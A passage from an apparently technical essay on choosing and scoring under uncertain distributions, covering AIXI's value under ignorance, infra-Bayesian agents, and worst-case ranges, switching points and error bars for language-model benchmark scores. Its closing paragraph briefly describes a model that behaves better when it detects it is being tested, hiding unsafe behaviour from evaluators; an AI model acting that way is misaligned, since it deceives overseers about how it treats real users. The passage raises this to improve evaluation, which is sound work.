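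### Committing to a policy at the start

A developer can also keep the original core, choose the policy with the best worst case over the whole task, and never reconsider it. In the urn, this means staying with "green or blue", which guarantees 2/3. A network trained on the worst case over whole episodes commits in this way if it acts as trained. An agent that replans during the task does not commit in this way unless its planning takes the original comparison into account.

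Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, solve the commitment problem when the core comes from a distortion of a known distribution. For CVaR on the worst tenth of cases, the risk of the total cost C is the minimum over q of

q + E[max(C − q, 0)] / 0.1.

For a fixed q, this is an ordinary expected cost, provided the state also records the agent's total cost so far. The developer solves the problem for different values of q and keeps the best solution. Other spectral measures need an increasing convex function in place of the number q, and Bäuerle and Glauner show how to approximate the search over such functions.

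Applying the risk measure at each step can give a different answer from applying it once to the total loss. Suppose each of two steps independently produces a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. The mean total loss in the worst tenth of cases is (0.01·2 + 0.09·1)/0.1 = 1.1. Taking the worst tenth at each step gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is the loss when both steps go wrong.

Another option is to change the updating rule. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff that keeps the agent consistent without a rectangular set. The drawback is that the agent's preferences after an observation depend on its earlier choices and on which options it had.

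### AIXI and missing probability

AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter, is a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of these programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For instance, if only two observations are possible, their probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.2 missing.

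Most work on AIXI treats the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to treat the 0.2 as ignorance about what comes next. The incomplete probabilities then form a convex capacity over infinite histories. Its core contains every distribution obtained by dividing the missing probability in any way among the continuations of the history after which the programs stopped producing output.

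If there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and 0 is one of them, then AIXI's usual value function is provably the Choquet integral of total discounted reward. It is therefore the minimum expected total discounted reward over this core. Under the usual definition, a history that stops keeps the reward received so far and adds nothing. The total is the same under the worst continuation in the core, which gives a reward of 0 forever.

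If 0 isn't a possible reward, the usual value and the Choquet integral differ. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 under both definitions. Always choosing the risky one is worth less under the usual definition, 2/3, but more under the Choquet integral, 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Adding the same amount to every reward can change the ranking under the usual definition, because a longer interaction collects more of it, but never changes the ranking under the Choquet integral.

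The theorem shows that two calculations agree when the worst possible future is worth the same as no future. Wyeth and Hutter call this almost a coincidence and don't take the theorem as a reason for pessimism. Reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't determine how an agent should act. An agent could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophical justification for some such rule. The pessimistic version has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its value from below under conditions where this generally fails for the death reading with negative rewards.

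The urn's reversal doesn't affect this agent, even though its core is generally not rectangular. The Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation over histories that may stop, so a policy that is best at the start remains best later. For this to hold, the agent has to keep using the same integral rather than updating each member of the core separately.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move, but only a set of distributions can describe the behavior of people, who may react to what the robot did earlier. Each hypothesis therefore assigns every action a credal set, and each time the robot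 takes that action, the outcome may follow any distribution in the set.

The learner's regret is its shortfall from the reward that the best action would guarantee if the learner knew the true hypothesis. If an arm of a slot machine guarantees 0.7 and happens to pay 0.8, the benchmark remains 0.7. This weaker target is necessary because, in some robust decision processes, any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For tasks with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that a learner's total regret after T episodes can be as low as about

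H·√(S³·A·T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Average regret per episode then falls like 1/√T, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many episodes. Under the previous bound, which grew like T^(2/3), it took 1,000 times as many.

Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time learner with regret of about √T for a simpler class of problems without states. Each hypothesis in this class is a set of linear equations linking the action to the mean outcome. They also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. Restrictions on a mean generally don't define a core, so neither result depends on capacities.

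Infra-Bayesian beliefs also go beyond credal sets. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, build them from triples of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, which value a reward function f at

λ·E_μ[f] + b.

The agent takes the lowest value over its set of triples. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes that didn't occur but adds to b the reward it would have expected from them.

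This addition restores the compensation that was lost in the urn example. If the ball isn't blue, each distribution keeps its weights of 1/3 on red and g on green, and its offset becomes 2/3 − g, the expected winnings from blue. "Green or blue" is then worth g + (2/3 − g) = 2/3 under every distribution. "Red or blue" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − g), which is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent keeps its original ranking without enlarging the set, but it has to keep track of what it would have earned in situations that never arose.

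Aryal and colleagues implemented such an agent for problems without states. In one test, the reward probabilities of two arms could change at every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, whose reward probability never fell below 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison each put all their prior probability on a single corner of the allowed range, and at some corners the first arm is better. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

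Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tested whether it could handle rewards that depend on its policy, not whether it could learn.

The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case across safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to each. The table shows results for the Bayesian agent that always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

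| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, which chooses actions by drawing a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs, did about as badly with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent. With the correct prior in mostly risky worlds, its catastrophe rate was 7.5 per cent and its median regret 28.8, both worse than the infra-Bayesian agent's. In those worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent beat the Bayesian agent in the table only when the prior was wrong by a factor of 99, and tied with it when the prior was correct. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe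 at each pull of the trapped arm. On those numbers, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who knows which arm is which should therefore avoid it whenever the probability of risk is above 4 per cent, which includes a fifty-fifty prior.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 out of a maximum of 40, so it pulled the worse arm almost every time. That much regret is reasonable if a catastrophe is intolerable, but it is high if a catastrophe means a loss of only 1,000. None of these problems has states, so the experiments don't yet test the agent on tasks where early actions change what it can do later.

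## Scoring a model when the test distribution is uncertain

When a developer evaluates a finished model, the only remaining choice is how much to weight each test result. If a core defines the plausible mixes of task categories, the developer can report the range of scores across those mixes instead of a single average.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. List the task categories so that every request belongs to exactly one, and measure the model's average score in each.
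2. State bounds on each category's share of real use, with the evidence for each bound.
3. Check that the resulting capacity has a non-empty core and is convex.
4. Sort the categories by score. Scores are rewards, so the Choquet integral with ν gives the lowest expected score and the integral with ν̄ gives the highest.
5. Report both, together with the distribution that produces the lowest.

The states should be categories, not individual test items, because a distortion over right-or-wrong items would only rank models by ordinary accuracy, as in training. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this problem for attributes with many values, such as age or prompt length. They train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, average the predicted loss over the share α of cases where it is highest, and correct for the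 second model's errors.

If a benchmark has no categories, the evaluator can create them. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) cluster questions on which a model's answer probabilities are similar. These clusters differ from model to model, so they are unsuitable for comparing two models, but the researchers got similar results with fixed clusters based on the text of the questions.

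### When the ranking changes

Suppose an evaluator compares two models, X and Y, on four kinds of request.

| | Writing | Coding | Maths | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Model X | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.870 |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.791 |

Under contamination with ε = 0.2, the lowest expected score for X is

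0.50 + 0.35·0.72 + 0.05·0.56 + 0.05·0.32 = 0.796.

The distribution that produces it is (0.32, 0.24, 0.16, 0.28), which nearly triples the share of medical requests. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ε. Its last column gives the range of X's lead when both models are scored on the same distribution.

| ε | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.791 | 0.079 |
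| 0.10 | 0.833 to 0.878 | 0.787 to 0.792 | 0.046 to 0.086 |
| 0.20 | 0.796 to 0.886 | 0.783 to 0.793 | 0.013 to 0.093 |
| 0.22 | 0.789 to 0.888 | 0.782 to 0.793 | 0.007 to 0.095 |
| 0.30 | 0.759 to 0.894 | 0.779 to 0.794 | −0.020 to 0.100 |

The lowest scores are 0.870 − 0.370ε for X and 0.791 − 0.041ε for Y. They are equal when ε = 0.079/0.329, or about 0.24. For larger ε, Y's lowest score is higher than X's.

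An evaluator should report this switching point along with a single score, so readers can judge the ranking without accepting the evaluator's choice of ε. Ideally, the evaluator should also state the switching point as a distribution, since ε means something different in each family.

| Family | ε at the switching point | Shares of writing, coding, maths and medical |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 |
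| ε-contamination | 0.24 | 0.30, 0.23, 0.15, 0.32 |
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 0.59 | 0, 0.27, 0.49, 0.24 |

If about a third of a hospital's requests are medical, the contamination row shows that X is the wrong choice. The likelihood-ratio row describes a service with no writing requests, so it fits few buyers.

Li and colleagues propose a similar figure for a single model: the smallest share of traffic for which every group of at least that size averages no less than a minimum score set by the evaluator. With a minimum of 0.75, X's figure is one third, because its medical and maths requests, plus a few coding requests, make up a third of traffic and average 0.75. Y meets the minimum for groups of any size.

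### One distribution for both models

Comparing two worst cases lets the opponent choose a separate distribution for each model. The worst case of the difference uses one distribution for both, and it is never larger than the difference between the worst cases:

min E[X − Y] ≤ min E[X] − min E[Y].

In the example, the two sides are equal for every convex capacity. X's lead is largest on writing and smallest on medical requests, and Y's scores never rank two categories in the opposite order. X's lead and Y's scores are therefore comonotonic, so the worst case of their sum is the sum of their worst cases. As a result, Y overtakes X in the worst case at the same ε at which X's smallest lead reaches zero.

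The equality disappears if Y's writing and medical scores are swapped. Call the resulting model Z, with scores of 0.75, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.80 and an average of 0.776. At ε = 0.26, X's worst case is 0.774, with the spare probability on medical requests, and Z's is 0.769, with the spare probability on writing. X therefore looks safer, but if the spare probability goes to medical requests for both models, Z scores 0.782 and beats X by 0.008. X's smallest lead over Z reaches zero at ε = 0.24, although X's worst case stays above Z's until ε = 0.27.

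Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model leads under every distribution in the core, so checking for overlap can mislead. At ε = 0.22, for example, the intervals for X and Y overlap slightly, but X leads by at least 0.007 throughout the core.

A company deciding whether to replace model Y with model X would serve the same users either way, so it needs the range of the difference between their scores. Each model's separate worst case matters to a developer who promises a minimum score.

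*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same-distribution idea to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes between pairs of answers. The method searches for a small set of votes whose removal would reverse the order of two models, then refits all the scores without those votes. Removing two of 57,477 votes, about 0.003 per cent, changed the top-ranked model. The refit confirms every reported reversal, but the search is approximate and can miss others. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more stable.

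### Reweighting real benchmarks

Zheng and Yang (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of reweighting in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another of equal ability. They kept the least biased half of the questions and roughly doubled their weight, so that each topic and difficulty level counted as much as before. To avoid circularity, they split the models' owners into two halves, chose the questions using one half's models, and ranked the other half's models.

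Overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of all comparisons between families reversed. The order was much less stable among models that started within one percentage point of each other. The table gives the percentage of these near ties that reversed, with random sets of questions of the same size and composition as a control.

| Benchmark | Least biased half | Random half |
|---|---|---|
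| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

A core over topics would have missed these reversals, because the topics' shares did not change. An evaluator who relies on categories therefore assumes that the mix within each one stays the same. Where that is doubtful, the evaluator can treat leads of less than a point as ties, or split the category further, which leaves fewer items in each part.

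Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks after removing between 5 and 50 per cent of the questions, taking out near-duplicates so that no subject dominated. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The comparison is somewhat biased because benchmarks where performance was uneven across subjects also lost more questions.

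### Sampling error in a robust score

The interval from 0.796 to 0.886 for X describes doubt about the mix of requests, and more test items won't narrow it. The category scores are also uncertain because each comes from a limited number of items. If the order of the categories is clear, the evaluator can treat the worst-case weights qᵢ as fixed. For right-or-wrong items, the standard error of the robust score is then

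√( Σ qᵢ²·sᵢ·(1 − sᵢ)/nᵢ ),

where sᵢ is the score in category i and nᵢ the number of items. Suppose the test has 1,000 items in proportion to the estimated shares, so only 100 are medical. The standard error is 0.010 for X's ordinary average and 0.016 for its worst case at ε = 0.2. The medical items account for 81 per cent of the variance of the worst case. With 95 per cent confidence at each end, the limits are 0.77 below the lowest score and 0.90 above the highest. The evaluator should report these alongside the interval itself.

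To keep the medical category's contribution to the error within ±h at 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs about

n = q²·s·(1 − s)·(1.96/h)²

medical items. With q = 0.28 and s = 0.5, that is 189 items for ±0.02 and 753 for ±0.01. Moving items between categories helps without enlarging the test. If 413 of the 1,000 items are medical and the rest are divided in the best way, the standard error falls from 0.016 to 0.011.

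These numbers assume that the items are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources. On GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school maths problem from a template, the standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten from each of ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95 per cent interval, which assumes independence, contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. If m items share each source and their results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. With Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, 100 problems from ten templates give a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would. An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier models' results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from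 12 software projects, Qiu used the results of ten submissions to predict how drawing tasks from fewer projects changes the standard deviation. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3 per cent of the median for 119 other submissions, but individual submissions varied much more.

Small categories also need a better formula for the error bars. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the standard 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions. When a model gets all 20 of 20 questions right, the standard interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, runs from 0.84 to 1. For categories with fewer than 25 cases, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024)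 uses a regression to borrow information from related groups.

For comparisons, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and calculating the error from the differences between their scores on each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that this can make a comparison several times more powerful, and another that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Reporting the switching point as ε = 0.24 with no range would be misleading. With 100 medical items, sampling error in that category alone gives a 95 per cent range of 0.15 to 0.43 if the two models' results are independent. If using the same questions produces a correlation of 0.5, the range is 0.17 to 0.36 with 100 items and 0.20 to 0.29 with 400.

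### Choosing the worst category after seeing the scores

If several categories are about equally hard, the model was probably unlucky on the one with the lowest observed score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in all four categories and each has 100 items, so each score has a standard error of 0.04. The lowest of the four scores then averages about 0.76, which is about 1.03 standard errors below the true accuracy.

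In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found the same effect when they measured how often a classifier's set of possible labels contains the right one. They simulated a method that is valid at 90 per cent in each of four groups. The lowest of the four rates averaged 84.2 per cent with 13 calibration cases in each of the two smallest groups, and 88.0 per cent with 250 in each. An evaluator who saw only the lowest rate would wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

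Any worst case over a core has this downward bias, because the minimum of several weighted averages is a concave function of the scores. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (Rajkumar, 2022) derives the bias for the lowest group from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function over noisy inputs is at most its value at the average input. Under contamination, only a share ε of the worst case depends on the lowest score, so with ε = 0.2 the bias in the example falls from 0.04 to 0.008. The highest score over the core is biased upward for the same reason, so the reported interval tends to be too wide.

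Rajkumar suggests choosing the worst group on one part of the data and scoring it on another. This removes the downward bias, but the chosen group may not be the true worst, so on average the score overstates worst-group performance, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety claim. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) resamples the test set 1,000 times and finds the worst group again each time. This reflects the uncertainty about which group is worst, but doesn't remove the downward bias.

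A more cautious method is to calculate a lower confidence limit for each of the four categories, with a 1.25 per cent chance of error in each, and apply the worst-case formula to these limits. Since raising a category's score never lowers the robust score, the result is a valid 95 per cent lower limit whichever category is worst. For X at ε = 0.2, Wilson limits give 0.73, compared with 0.77 when the weights are fixed.

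It often isn't worth finding out which category is the worst. Y scores 0.75 on medical questions and 0.78 on maths. An evaluator would need about 3,100 items in each category to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that Y is weaker on medical questions, according to the standard formula for planning test sizes used in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. Yet putting the spare probability on maths instead would change Y's worst case at ε = 0.2 by less than 0.01.

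### What no reweighting can reveal

Reweighting test results can't show how a model would handle a request that nobody tested. In Qiu's most concentrated design, each test drew all 40 tasks from one software project, and nine of the 12 projects were too small to be drawn. No weighting of the results could therefore give an unbiased score for the whole benchmark. Small changes in wording can also affect scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) tested seven models on 20 variations of each question and found that the original questions overstated some models' accuracy and understated others'.

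The evaluator can add an "untested" category whose score could be anything from 0 to 1. If untested requests make up 5 per cent of the total, X's interval at ε = 0.2 widens to 0.756 to 0.892. The effect on comparisons is larger, because X could fail every untested request while Y gets them all right. Even with ε = 0, an untested share of 7.3 per cent is enough to cancel X's lead.

**Leaked test items.** Some test items may have been in a model's training data. Researchers also call this contamination, but it is unrelated to ε. Suppose half the items in every category had leaked and X answered all of those correctly. Its accuracy on new items would be 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0, for an average of 0.74 under the estimated shares. This is below the supposed worst case of 0.796, although the mix of requests hasn't changed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues likewise warn that uniform performance across subjects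 doesn't rule out leaked items, flawed annotations or narrow coverage.

**Wrong labels and graders.** If up to 4 per cent of the grades in each category are wrong, the interval has to widen by 0.04 at each end. Errors that favour X and count against Y could change the difference between them by 0.08, slightly more than X's average lead. Adding test items doesn't solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that variation from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) stays the same as the number of items grows. It cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. Evaluators can measure part of this variation by repeating the test with other prompts and judges, but they will still miss an error that all the judges share, as happens with reward models.

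A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. If it gives safe answers to 99 per cent of test requests in every category, every distribution in the core produces a score of 0.99, so the interval has no width, however unsafe the model is with real users. To detect the difference, evaluators need records of real use or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.
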